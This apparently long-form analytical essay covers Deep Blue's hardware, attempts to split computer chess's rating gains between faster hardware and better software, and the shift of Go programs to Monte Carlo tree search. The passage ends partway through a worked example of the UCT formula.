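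The move generator is a grid of 64 cells, one for each square. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sends signals along the lines it attacks, and a circuit selects the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reaches. That piece's square then sends signals back along every possible line of attack, and the circuit selects the least valuable attacker. If a pawn can take a queen, the chip tries that capture first. This gives alpha-beta search the good move order it needs. Software would waste time examining every possible capture just to produce one move, but the 64 cells work at the same time.

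The evaluation function has two stages. The fast stage takes one clock cycle and adds up the large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. If the result is clearly too good or too bad to matter, the chip stops there. Otherwise the slow stage takes 11 cycles to scan the board column by column, scoring features such as pins, pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. At realistic depths, only about 15% of positions need the slow stage.

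Extra chess knowledge slows the search in an ordinary program. Hsu avoided much of this slowdown by building the knowledge into hardware, where it took up space on the chip instead of search time. The evaluation function filled two thirds of the 1995 chip, while the search controller filled only about 5%.

The chip was not especially advanced for its day. The Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2* lists a clock speed of 24 MHz and a quarter as many transistors as a Pentium 2. The chip took about ten cycles per position, so it searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu's estimates of how much ordinary computing this replaced vary widely. The 1995 paper allows 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position, while the 1999 article allows up to 40,000. At the full machine's 200 million positions a second, the first estimate implies about half a trillion instructions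 a second and the second up to eight trillion. The chip had become more complicated between the two estimates, but a comparison of Deep Blue with general-purpose computers can still easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Thirty workstations and 480 chips

The 1995 plan was for a single rack of 1,024 chips that would search a billion positions a second, as originally forecast. For the 1997 match, the team instead used an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 nodes. Each node was a workstation controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480.

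In a 12-ply search, one node searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand positions, and shared them among all 30 nodes. The nodes searched four more plies in software, producing about a thousand new positions from each one, and passed these to the chips. The chips searched the last four plies, then followed captures and some checks until the position was quiet.

This division let the programmers make the software's search as selective as they liked without slowing the machine, because the software handled less than 1% of the positions. It still controlled two thirds of the search depth. The search extended forcing lines to about 40 plies, compared with 12 for the basic search. Some experiments suggested that the machine would have been much stronger if the chips had used these extensions too, but Hsu thought adding them was too risky in the time available.

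The 480 chips could in theory search about a billion positions a second, but their sustained speed was 200 million. At that speed, they searched 36 billion positions in three minutes, the usual time for a move. Parallel search also wastes some work, so the useful speed was lower still.

### After the 1996 defeat

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, running at roughly half the speed it reached the next year. It won the first game, and the match was tied after four. According to Hsu, Kasparov had by then identified its weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily. Hsu compares this with a 1984 match in which David Levy, an international master about as strong as Cray Blitz, beat the program 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses. In his conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu describes Deep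 Thought as a tournament grandmaster "but not a match GM", since a human who plays a machine repeatedly can learn from its mistakes.

The planning calculation had allowed 200 points for this kind of preparation. Kasparov had said in 1990 that he would prepare this way.

The team responded by putting chess knowledge ahead of speed. For the revised chip, Hsu added circuits to detect repeated positions and to help discard irrelevant moves just before the quiet-position search. He made the weight of each positional feature adjustable from software so that the team could respond when Kasparov found a new weakness, and they changed the weights between games in 1997. Grandmasters worked on the project, including Joel Benjamin, who suggested improvements to the evaluation function. Before the rematch, Discover's *Deeper Blue?* reported that the team had learned "the hard way" that computing speed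 was not enough.

Hsu estimated that further work on the software could have made Deep Blue two to four times as fast, adding 60 to 120 rating points under IBM's rule. The programmers worked on its chess knowledge instead. A newer manufacturing process and a new design could have raised each chip's speed to about 30 million positions a second, and IBM had built at least one SP computer with more than 4,000 processors. With enough money, IBM could therefore have built a machine over a hundred times as fast. Hsu left the chip's speed alone mainly because he thought it was adequate and a redesign was risky.

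The Deep Blue team's choices are some of the best evidence about what limited playing strength, because the team had the most at stake and had to decide where another month of work would help most. At Deep Thought's speed, they chose faster hardware. By 1996, when their machine already searched about 100 million positions a second, they thought adding chess knowledge would help more. They might have been wrong, and their judgment applies only to a machine that was already that fast.

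### A slow chip against fast PCs

In early 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so it searched about as many positions per second as the best commercial programs did on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro processor. Hsu's team played it against two of those programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger. That is about right, since a player with a 200-point advantage expects to score 76% of the points and would win ten games in a row, if none were drawn, only about 6% of the time.

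After thirty more games, some played with several chips on one workstation, the total score was 38 out of 40. According to a listener's notes, posted to the Computer Chess Club, Hsu said in a talk that the evaluation function was the key to success and credited the 10–0 result to the team's work on typical computer weaknesses.

In 1990 Hsu and colleagues wrote that Deep Thought's evaluation function still seemed to lag behind those of the top commercial machines. If Hsu's estimate from the ten games is right, his chip was now at least 200 points ahead of two top commercial programs at equal speed. Under IBM's rule, that lead is equivalent to a tenfold increase in speed, more than the four- to sevenfold increase from Deep Thought to Deep Thought 2. Hsu warned that the results had no bearing on real playing strength, because his chips repeatedly exploited the same positional weaknesses in the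 PC programs. The lead was probably worth less against human players, who would not have had those weaknesses.

The contest was also equal only in positions per second. By Hsu's count, even the slowed chip performed the equivalent of roughly 7 to 14 billion ordinary instructions a second, far more than the PC could execute. A PC program with the same evaluation function would have searched many fewer positions. The ten games therefore show that better evaluation added a lot of strength, but it took special hardware to compute that evaluation quickly enough, so speed and knowledge acted as complements.

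### What six games can show

Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 in the rematch. Kasparov was rated about 2815, which gives Deep Blue a performance rating of about 2875, though Hsu said that nobody should take this figure too seriously. Even allowing for the three draws, the 95% range for Deep Blue's expected score is about 31% to 86%, or ratings from roughly 2675 to 3130.

Deep Blue's improvement since 1996 is no easier to measure. Its score against Kasparov rose from 2 points out of 6 to 3.5, a gain of nearly 180 rating points relative to him, while one doubling of speed should have added 60. The remaining 120 can't be confidently credited to the new evaluation, because the same machine's scores in two six-game matches could easily differ by a point and a half.

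Regan's method avoids part of this problem by rating the moves, of which there were more than 200 in each match.

| Games | Positions per second | Rating of the machine's moves | Rating of the opponents' moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1988 | 750,000 | 2780 ± 230 | 2400 ± 265 |
| Larsen, 1993 | 3 to 5 million | 2820 ± 215 | 2800 ± 210 |
| Copenhagen, 1993 | 3 to 5 million | 2720 ± 210 | 2340 ± 295 |
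| Kasparov, 1996 | About 100 million | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Kasparov, 1997 | About 200 million | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |

By this measure, Deep Blue played slightly worse in the match it won. The difference of 65 points has a margin of error of about 275, so the moves are consistent with a large improvement, no improvement or a decline. Kasparov played more than 200 points below his rating in both matches. He may have played badly, but Regan's method measures a player's accuracy better than it measures how difficult the player makes the opponent's decisions. A machine that made those decisions harder would lower its opponent's figure without raising its own.

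Between Long Beach and the 1997 match, the machine's speed increased about 270-fold, which under IBM's rule should have added 485 points. Regan's estimates rise by only 70, with a margin of error of about 300. At face value, that gain is too small even for the extra speed alone, without counting the new knowledge. But the comparison is imperfect, because Deep Thought's opponents at Long Beach were much weaker than Kasparov, and because Regan's method in effect measures similarity to the engine Rybka 3, so it is less able to distinguish between players as their ratings approach 3100.

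Match results give a higher figure. The machine went from about 350 points below Kasparov in 1989 to about 60 above him in 1997, a gain of 410 points over eight doublings in speed, or about 50 per doubling. The figure of 50 includes the effect of every change the team made, yet it is slightly less than the 60 that IBM's rule attributed to speed. Given the uncertainty in the 1997 match alone, it could be anywhere from about 25 to 80.

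### Where the forecasts came out

Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts of 1990. It beat the world champion in a match but was nowhere near 500 points above him. Moravec's chart fits a nearly straight line through the machines up to Deep Thought 2. It shows Deep Blue well below that line, at 13 plies and a rating of 2700 to 2750.

Deep Blue fell short of the forecast partly because it searched 200 million positions a second instead of a billion. At 200 points per ply, the lower speed should have lowered its rating by about 180 points. That reduces the forecast to 320 points above Kasparov, which was probably still too high, since it lies just outside the 95% range from the six games. The later planning calculation was much more accurate. In that calculation, the machine would equal Kasparov at 150 million positions a second, and at 200 million it finished slightly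 ahead of him. However, the calculation assumed that the whole gain would come from speed.

Berliner's group had forecast what would happen if knowledge stayed at its 1990 level, but knowledge did not stay at that level. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists the single-chip search engine, the massively parallel system, the emphasis on search extensions and the complex evaluation function among the reasons for the victory. Only the first two are mainly about speed. The match therefore doesn't refute the group's forecast, even though a machine much faster than Hitech became champion within seven years of it.

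In his slides, Hsu narrows his original claim, saying that speed "appears to be a necessary condition" but might not be enough. That seems right for the programs of the 1990s, since nobody then came close to beating Kasparov in a match at normal time limits without a very fast machine. It doesn't hold for every program, because Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern engine reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC.

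## How much of the progress in chess came from hardware?

Between 1957 and 2019 the best chess programs rose from novice strength to ratings above 3500, and their machines became about a hundred million times as fast. Estimates of hardware's share of the improvement depend on the method. Fitting a line to ratings plotted against computing power attributes nearly all of it to hardware. Running new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones gives a share anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

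### A line through sixty years

Thompson and colleagues (Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson of Belle) collected data on 31 programs, from Alex Bernstein's of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 of 2019. They took ratings from games against humans up to 2006 and from the world computer championship after that. They measured computing power in positions searched per second, and the line that fits best is

rating = 1078 + 242 × log10(computing power).

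Each tenfold increase in speed goes with 242 more rating points. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. Computing power grew by an average of 38% a year, or 0.14 on the log10 scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that corresponds to 34 points a year, close to the average yearly rise in ratings of 37.6 points.

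These results would look much the same if hardware deserved only half the credit. Suppose a tenfold increase in speed really adds 121 points, and new ideas add 17 points a year on any machine. Speed then contributes 0.14 × 121, or 17 points a year, and ratings rise by 34 in all. But the ideas arrive in the same years as the faster machines, so a line fitted to speed alone combines the two effects:

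121 + 17/0.14 = 242 points per tenfold increase.

A close fit between ratings and hardware speed shows only that the two rose together. Steady progress in software over the same period would make the slope steeper but add almost nothing to the 12% of variation in ratings left unexplained, so the fit would be just as close.

Levy and Newborn supported the figure of 200 points per ply by showing that the best programs of 1978 to 1989 gained 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed. Grace found the same problem in this older argument, which works only if software made roughly no progress in those eleven years.

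Positions per second also depends partly on software. A programmer who rewrites a move generator to run twice as fast increases the program's "computing power" without changing the hardware. The regression likewise counts all the speed of Deep Blue's special chips as computing power.

The line fits worst after 1997. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, it predicts a rating of 3087, about 200 points above the machine's performance against Kasparov. It also implies that a program would need to search about 16 billion positions a second to reach 3547, the highest rating in the paper. A good desktop PC of 2021 ran Stockfish 8 at 71 million positions a second, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Much of the rise since Deep Blue must have come from software, even though championship machines are faster than desktops and engines' ratings against one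 another are probably inflated.

Thompson and colleagues expected readers to object that a correlation between two rising trends doesn't show cause. They reply that the causal claim rests on experiments, not on the regression. Engineers in the fields they study have repeatedly shown that more computing improves results. Owners also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines, which they would hardly have done if it made no difference. (They allow that chess since 1997 may be an exception, because spending on chess machines fell after Kasparov's defeat.)

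This shows that hardware helps, which few people in the dispute deny, but not how much of the historical rise it produced. An estimate of that share should use the gain measured by experiment instead of the slope of the regression. On the Swedish list, doubling the speed added between 32 and 69 points, or 106 to 229 per tenfold increase. If computing power grew at the rate in the paper, hardware would have added 15 to 32 points a year, or about 40% to 85% of the progress. The paper's own figure also isn't for hardware alone, because its conclusion groups computing power with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

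The paper also runs a stricter statistical check that compares changes from one program to the next instead of levels, which removes the shared trend. In this check, a tenfold increase in computing power adds 93 points, with a 95% range of about −15 to 201, and computing power accounts for 3% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues note that the check is harsh because programmers need time to exploit a new machine. It is also noisy, with a typical error of over 1,700 points, so it is weak evidence for either side.

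### New engines on old machines

If hardware had produced nearly all the progress, a modern engine on an old machine would play only slightly better than the engines of that machine's day. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested this by simulating 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, released in 2016, slower copies of it and a series of older engines. It then used benchmarks from old computers to match each search speed to a processor. Stockfish 8 had Kasparov's rating of 2850 when slowed to 68 MIPS, and a 100 MHz Intel 486, introduced in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS.

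With this software, an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates that the better software was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times the computing power. The advantage shrinks on still older machines, since no algorithm can play well when it can search very few positions.

Hippke puts the error in computing power at perhaps 20% and certainly below 50%, which is small compared with a factor of 100. The assumptions matter more. Every copy of Stockfish had the same amount of memory, which a 1994 PC might not have had. But *Useful data* reports that a one-megabyte transposition table weakened Stockfish by only 48 points in one-minute games. Stockfish 8 searches fewer positions per move at Kasparov's level than it did in those games, so a small table should weaken it less.

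For older machines, memory is a bigger problem. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess* (2025), a poster called mclane suggested testing for real progress in algorithms by checking whether the program fits into the 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory of an early chess computer. If it doesn't, mclane argued, the improvement may come from hardware rather than software. This test is reasonable for judging what a programmer could have done in 1985, but much too strict for a 1994 PC.

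The date is less certain than the general result. In 2021 Hippke repeated the estimate with measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on old PCs and moved the date for reaching Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997, but the published figures seem to point to an earlier date. On the new curve, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level of 2850 at about 83,000 positions per move. This takes 3,700 positions a second at 22.5 seconds per move, the pace of the rating list that anchors the curve. A 386 from 1989 searched 1,000 positions a second and a Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200, which again gives a date of about 1994. At three minutes per move, even the 386 would be fast enough. A date of 1997 would require the engine to move after about a second.

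The 386 is weak evidence, though, because the curve is steep and uneven at such low speeds, and a rating of 2850 on an engine list may not correspond to 2850 against humans.

Silver (2014) ran a smaller test, described in *Komodo 8*, after hearing two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, say that engines had improved in the past ten years only because computers were faster. He matched Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a modern desktop PC with four processor cores. To compare the machines' speeds, he timed Komodo searching 20 plies from the starting position on each. The phone took about 50 times as long.

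Silver had to enter the moves by hand, so he played only six games, with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds per move. The phone won four and drew two. An equally strong phone would win all four decisive games one time in 16, so the match doesn't quite prove that the phone was stronger. But even if the two sides were only equal, eight years of software improvements would have made up for hardware that was 50 times slower.

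ChessBase, which published the article, sells Komodo. Readers raised several objections. One thought, based on general benchmarks, that phones were only 8 to 10 times slower than such PCs. Another timed a chess engine on his own phone and PC and found the PC 41 times faster. A better objection is that a program from 2006 may not use a processor from 2014 efficiently. Silver measured the speed difference with Komodo, and it may have been smaller for Shredder.

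Two longer matches from the Swedish association, listed by a forum poster called Uri in *Hardware vs Software*, avoid some of these problems. Rybka 3 ran on one 1.2 GHz processor, while its opponents had four 2.4 GHz processors, or roughly six times the effective speed. Rybka beat Deep Shredder 11 by 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II. Both opponents were clearly stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor engine of 2005, so Uri concluded that three years of software progress were worth more than a tenfold speedup. Another poster objected that there had been better and worse programs in 1995 too. Rybka's lead over weaker rivals of its own day does partly reflect its author's skill, but comparing it with the best engine of 2005 is fair.

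### Old engines on new machines

A rating list that keeps its hardware fixed measures the gains from software alone. Grace used one such list to compare Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, with later engines. Rybka 4.1 was just over 200 points stronger, and the top version of Komodo in 2013 was 256 points stronger. Komodo's lead amounts to roughly 37 points a year, compared with the 50 or so points a year that chess programs had gained over four decades from hardware and software together.

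But nearly all of this gain came in one jump, and changes in the list's rating method may have distorted the later figures, so these seven years are a poor guide to the previous thirty. Overall, Grace estimates that hardware produced about half of all progress in chess, but warns that the evidence is very noisy.

*Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) summarises Hyatt's comparison of versions of his own program, Crafty, over a longer period. On the same hardware, the 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Hyatt found in experiments that doubling the speed added about 80 points, so a thousandfold speedup, or about ten doublings, would add about 800. By this estimate, hardware accounts for more than two thirds of the total gain. Hyatt doubted that the total was really over 1,100 points, but he thought the ratio was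 about right.

When Hyatt, posting as bob in *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware. Some results*, reported the 360-point gain, the chess programmer Don Dailey drew the opposite conclusion from it, answering that it proved software to be the bigger contributor. They disagreed partly about which software to count. A poster in *Final results* pointed out that Crafty's gain equals the progress of software in general only if Crafty was as close to the best program in 2010 as in 1995. If Crafty had fallen 200 to 300 points behind, software in general had gained about 600 points. Hyatt had said in *harware vs software advances* that he would have to add 200 to 300 points for Rybka.

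Hardware's share also depends on which machine the comparison starts from. In the same discussion, Dann Corbit recalled that DEC's 64-bit Alpha processor was far faster than Intel's when it came out. A comparison that starts from an Alpha therefore attributes less of the progress to hardware than one that starts from a Pentium. The value of a doubling in speed matters too. If each doubling adds 60 points instead of 80, ten doublings add 600, which equals the higher estimate for software.

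*Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, by Kai Laskos, compares leading engines at intervals of seven or eight years and estimates how much of each rating gain came from faster processors, counting only a single core. Mephisto Roma was rated 2070 in 1987 and Rebel 6 was rated 2350 in 1994, and Laskos attributes 150 of those 280 points to hardware. From Rebel 6 to Shredder in 2002, the rating rose another 400 points, 300 of them from hardware by the same estimate.

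The cleanest recent test is Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), which compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power closed 189 Elo points of the gap between the two versions. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13.

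Hippke's figures put hardware's share of the progress at 23% to 33%, lower than Hippke's own estimate of 30% to 50%. The faster processor added 189 points. On equal hardware, the two Stockfish versions are 379 points apart on a public rating list and 631 points apart in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke divided 189 by each of these gaps, but they measure only the software gain. The total gain also includes the 189 points from hardware, so hardware's share is 189 out of 568, or 33%, on the public list, and 189 out of 820, or 23%, in Stockfish's own tests.

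Measuring progress in computing power instead of rating points avoids having to choose between the two gaps. Better software was worth a 32-fold increase in computing power, or five doublings, and hardware supplied an eightfold increase, or three doublings, so hardware's share of the total is 37.5%. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less each, and Hippke only assumes that the result holds for slower games.

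| Comparison | Years | Points from hardware | Points from software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mephisto Roma to Rebel 6 | 1987–1994 | 150 | 130 | 54% |
| Rebel 6 to Shredder | 1994–2002 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Crafty | 1995–2010 | 800 | 360 | 69% |
| Crafty, plus Rybka's lead | 1995–2010 | 800 | 560 to 660 | 55% to 59% |
| Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 189 | 379 to 631 | 23% to 33% |

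Hardware's share of the progress was probably higher in the 1990s than in the 2010s, so a single percentage for the whole history of computer chess would hide the change. Hyatt's thousandfold speedup in 15 years is a doubling every 18 months, while Hippke's eightfold speedup in eight years is a doubling every 32 months. Slower hardware progress alone would have lowered the share, and each doubling also adds less playing strength to a stronger engine.

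### The four corners

These shares are based on the assumption that the hardware and software gains are additive. Testing this assumption requires ratings for both engines on both machines, and the Swedish list contains several complete sets. Corbit posted the December 2014 edition in Constance's thread *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*. It rates pairs of engine versions on both the association's old single-processor Athlon and its newer four-core machine.

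| Versions | Old engine, old machine | Old engine, new machine | New engine, old machine | New engine, new machine | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 8 and 10.1 | 2754 | 2860 | 2862 | 2966 | −2 |
| Shredder 8 and 11 | 2800 | 2884 | 2895 | 3012 | +33 |
| Fritz 8 and 11 | 2780 | 2896 | 2911 | 3060 | +33 |
| Hiarcs 11 and 14 | 2875 | 2988 | 3111 | 3200 | −24 |

Shredder gained 212 points in all. Starting from the old engine on the old machine, the new machine adds 84 points, or 40% of the total, and the new engine then adds 128. If the engine changes first, it adds 95 points and the machine then adds 117, or 55% of the total. The order matters because 33 points, the interaction, appear only when both change:

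3012 − 2884 − 2895 + 2800 = 33.

Some of the gain appeared only when the new engine ran on the new machine, so it can't be credited to hardware or software alone. Splitting it equally would give hardware 47% of the total progress, but an equal split is a convention for sharing credit, not a measurement.

For Junior, the interaction is nearly zero and hardware gets half the credit in either order. Each interaction combines four ratings, so its margin of error is about 50 points, larger than any of the four values in the table. Their average is +10. Over a few years of software and a roughly sixfold speedup, hardware and software gains therefore seem to add up fairly well. (Some engines ran as single-processor editions on the old machine, which muddies the comparison a little.)

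The Swedish list also shows how a rating history can mix gains from hardware with gains from software. Its top rating jumped in 2008, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the jump as four years of progress at once and attributes it partly to new hardware and partly to software. Grace noticed that the association had introduced its new machine and Rybka 3 at the same time. The 2014 list has ratings that separate the two changes, if the software is changed first. On the old machine, Rybka 2.3.1 was rated 2920 and Rybka 3 was rated 3073, a gain of 153 points from software. On the new machine, Rybka 3 was rated 3194, another 121 points. The list has no rating for Rybka 2.3.1 on the new machine, so it is unknown whether the older program would have gained the same amount from the hardware.

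Over 25 years the interaction could be much larger, but the evidence is weaker. Hippke matched Rebel 6 against a modern Stockfish on modern hardware, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which was too one-sided to measure the gap. A longer run of 1,911 games produced 18 draws and no wins for Rebel, which implies a gap of about 940 points and puts Rebel on a modern machine at about 2700. Combined with Hippke's estimates for Stockfish 8 and the Swedish rating for Rebel, this gives rough ratings for both the old and the new engine on both old and new hardware.

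| | Pentium, 90 MHz | PC of about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2300 | 2700 |
| Stockfish 8 | 2950 | 3400 |

Hardware accounts for 400 of the 1,100 points if it is counted first and 450 if it is counted last, or about 40% either way. But the ratings behind these figures aren't comparable, because Rebel had only about two seconds per move in its games on the modern machine, against three minutes on the Swedish list. That is a difference of more than six doublings in thinking time. If each doubling is worth 30 to 60 points, Rebel's rating on the modern machine at tournament speed would be about 2900 to 3100. Hardware's share would then be 55% to 73% if counted first, but still 41% if counted last. The interaction would be negative, meaning that the old engine gains more from the new machine than the new engine does.

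Rating lists also anchor their scales differently. Hippke took the 2415 rating for Rebel on the Pentium from a Swedish association's 1996 list, but the association later lowered its scale by 100 points, a quarter of the 400-point hardware gain in the table.

Christiano, who had proposed the swap experiments, preferred to measure each kind of progress by the computing power it would have saved. In a LessWrong discussion in late 2021 about forecasts of human-level AI, he took the 1995 world computer chess championship, which Fritz won, as an example. He estimated that modern software would have cut the spending on computing needed to win by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of far more than 1,000. These factors equal about 5.6 doublings for software and at least ten for hardware, so hardware's share of the total is at least 64%.

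Christiano's estimate rests on Stockfish 8 and on graphs that Hippke had made for him, which neither had yet written up. He chose that version to exclude engines with neural evaluation, which take a lot of computing power to develop. The estimate also applies to only one level of play. He added that software looks far more important at the level of 2015, because nobody could realistically give the old engines enough computing power to reach it. Hippke's results fit this pattern. Better software reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at Kasparov's level, compared with 50 at the level of the 1995 championship.

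### Ideas that needed fast machines

Programmers found many of a new engine's features with the help of fast computers, but all these comparisons treat the engine as if it could have been written at any time. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano asked experimenters to leave out knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old engine's team could have used. His examples were endgame tables, opening books and values learned from very large numbers of games. Hippke estimates that the largest endgame tables, which fill 140 terabytes, add about 50 points.

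Testing probably matters more than endgame tables because it affects every part of an engine. Stockfish's developers test each change in thousands of fast games. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) reproduces their figures for how small an improvement these tests can detect. In the shortest games, a speedup of 0.24%, worth half a rating point, has an even chance of passing.

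Measuring a difference in strength to within one Elo point with 95% confidence takes about 230,000 games if half are drawn. A 1995 Pentium ran Stockfish 8 about 11,500 times more slowly than a fast 2021 desktop PC, so a test that took the PC a day would take the Pentium more than 31 years if it searched the same number of positions. A programmer in 1995 could have tested with shallower searches, but would still have needed a very large number of games. Thompson's 20-game matches on Belle couldn't reliably detect a difference of 100 points.

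Stockfish contains many small improvements that no team in 1995 could have confirmed by playing games. A few hundred changes worth one Elo point each would add up to a large part of the rating gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Nobody has measured what share of the software gain came from changes this small.

A large improvement, such as a search method that adds 200 Elo points, shows up in only 20 or 30 games. Hsu thought of singular extensions by noticing how programs went wrong in forced lines. A programmer with a slow machine could in principle have found the main pruning methods too, but might have had trouble seeing their value. Stockfish's pruning helps only in deep searches, so a shallow test on a slow machine could have made a good idea look useless.

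Robert Houdart, who wrote the engine Houdini, gave another reason why software improved. In an interview that Grace quotes, he said that two decades earlier a programmer had to invent every part of an engine, while he could take ideas from open-source engines and internet forums. Fans had also donated computers for his tests. Shared ideas spread through cheap computers and networks, so hardware contributed to them indirectly, apart from running the engine on a faster processor. Grace looked in the rating lists for a burst of progress from open-source engines and didn't find one.

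The experiments on old machines also have a bias in the other direction. They probably understate how well programs using modern ideas could have played on those machines, because today's programmers optimise for today's hardware. Hippke thinks that running Stockfish 8 unchanged on an old PC might waste a factor of a few in speed, and Christiano would have preferred to test an engine from a team that was still working on very small computers. However, some of the modern ideas needed modern machines to discover.

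## Go: slow computers or a missing method?

Chess programmers had their basic method by the early 1950s, so the dispute about chess is over how much of the later progress came from faster machines and how much from refinements to that method. Go programmers began replacing the chess design with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and by 2009 the best programs held expert amateur ranks on the full board. This change of method makes Go the hardest case for the view that hardware speed explains progress. That view holds for Go only if much older machines were too slow for Monte Carlo tree search to work, since otherwise Go was held back by a missing idea.

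### Why the chess recipe failed

A Go player has about 250 legal moves on the full 19×19 board. Thompson and colleagues count more than 130,000 possible positions after one move by each side, compared with 400 in chess. Even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would have a branching factor of about 16, the square root of 250, so searching one ply deeper would take four doublings of speed. A thousandfold speedup would add 2.5 plies, compared with 3.9 for a chess program with a branching factor of six.

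Bouzy and Cazenave had already ruled out the size of the tree as the main reason Go programs were weak, since they were also weak on the smaller 9×9 board. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) attributes the weakness to the lack of quiet positions. In Go, unlike chess, most positions are still unsettled when no capture is available. If a program can't determine whether a large group of stones will live or die, searching two plies deeper usually leads to another position where it still can't.

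Speed was valuable in chess because programs had a fast evaluation that became more reliable when they applied it a few moves further ahead, and Go had no such evaluation.

### Faster machines before 2006

The older kind of Go program could make little use of extra time. GNU Go, a free program built on hand-written Go knowledge, was one of the strongest opponents available to researchers. When Coulom played his own program against it on the 9×9 board, GNU Go took about 22 seconds per game, while his program took up to 16 minutes. On a machine ten times as fast, GNU Go at that setting would have played the same moves in about two seconds.

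Old-style programs did improve. The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. Grace finds that the handicap the best programs needed fell by a little under one stone a year, though in jumps. The record fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year and did not change in three other years. Nobody recorded the hardware, but these jumps seem more likely to have come from new programs than from steadily faster processors.

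Monte Carlo Go without a tree is a better test of speed, because the program estimates who is winning by playing random games quickly to the end, called playouts, and can always play more of them. Bouzy and Helmstetter revived Brügmann's 1993 approach in two programs, Olga and Oleg, described in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* (2003). On a 2 GHz computer, Olga ran 7,000 playouts a second on a 9×9 board and Oleg ran 10,000. Oleg with 10,000 playouts per move beat a copy with 1,000 by an average of 12.7 points on the board, but a copy with 100,000 beat the 10,000-playout version by only 3.2.

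The standard deviation of a single game's result was about 15 points, so these margins correspond to winning roughly 80% and 58% of games. The first tenfold increase in playouts added about 240 rating points, and the second added about 60, or 18 per doubling.

More playouts helped Oleg so little because they made its estimates more precise but didn't change what it was estimating. An average over random games measures how well a move does when both sides play badly afterwards. Brügmann had already noticed this effect in his program Gobble, which kept making pointless threats because a random opponent often fails to answer them.

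The obvious repair is to include the opponent's best reply. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried this by averaging playouts after every pair of moves and applying minimax to the averages. Both programs became slightly weaker, by 2.1 and 2.4 points a game, although Olga now took two hours per game instead of ten minutes. (The margin of error was about 3 points, so the change may have made no difference.)

They suggested a statistical explanation. If eleven moves are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 too high on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. Minimax repeats this selection at every level of the tree, choosing the highest estimate at one level and the lowest at the next. Extra playouts shrink the error only slowly, so reducing it much required far faster hardware.

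### Monte Carlo tree search

Coulom solved this problem in Crazy Stone by letting the tree and the averages grow together. His program doesn't first average and then apply minimax. It repeats one short cycle thousands of times:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already stored in its tree. At each position it prefers moves that have done well so far, but sometimes tries others.
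2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position as a new node.
3. **Playout.** From there it plays random or nearly random moves to the end of the game and counts the score.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through, counting a win for one side as a loss for the other.

The program can stop at any time and play the move it has tried most often. It runs more playouts through good moves, so their branches grow deeper. It also runs more playouts through the opponent's good replies, which corrects the flaw in Oleg. A pointless threat looks good at first, but once the program has found the refutation, most playouts through that threat include the refutation, and the threat's average falls.

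Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied the best-known selection rule, also in 2006. They borrowed it from a problem about a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine, but can only find out which it is by spending money on the others. Their method, UCT, treats every position in the tree as a row of slot machines, and chooses the move with the highest value of

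W/N + c·√(ln t / N),

where N is the number of playouts that began with the move, W is the number of those that won, t is the number of playouts for all the moves together, and c sets how much the program explores. The first term is the winning rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move and slowly grows while it tries others.

Coulom's slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, show three moves with 4 wins from 9 playouts, 2 from 6, and 14 from 15. That makes 30 playouts, and the natural logarithm of 30 is 3.40. With c set to √2, the value in the original gambling rule, the formula gives:

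| Move | Wins / playouts | Winning rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
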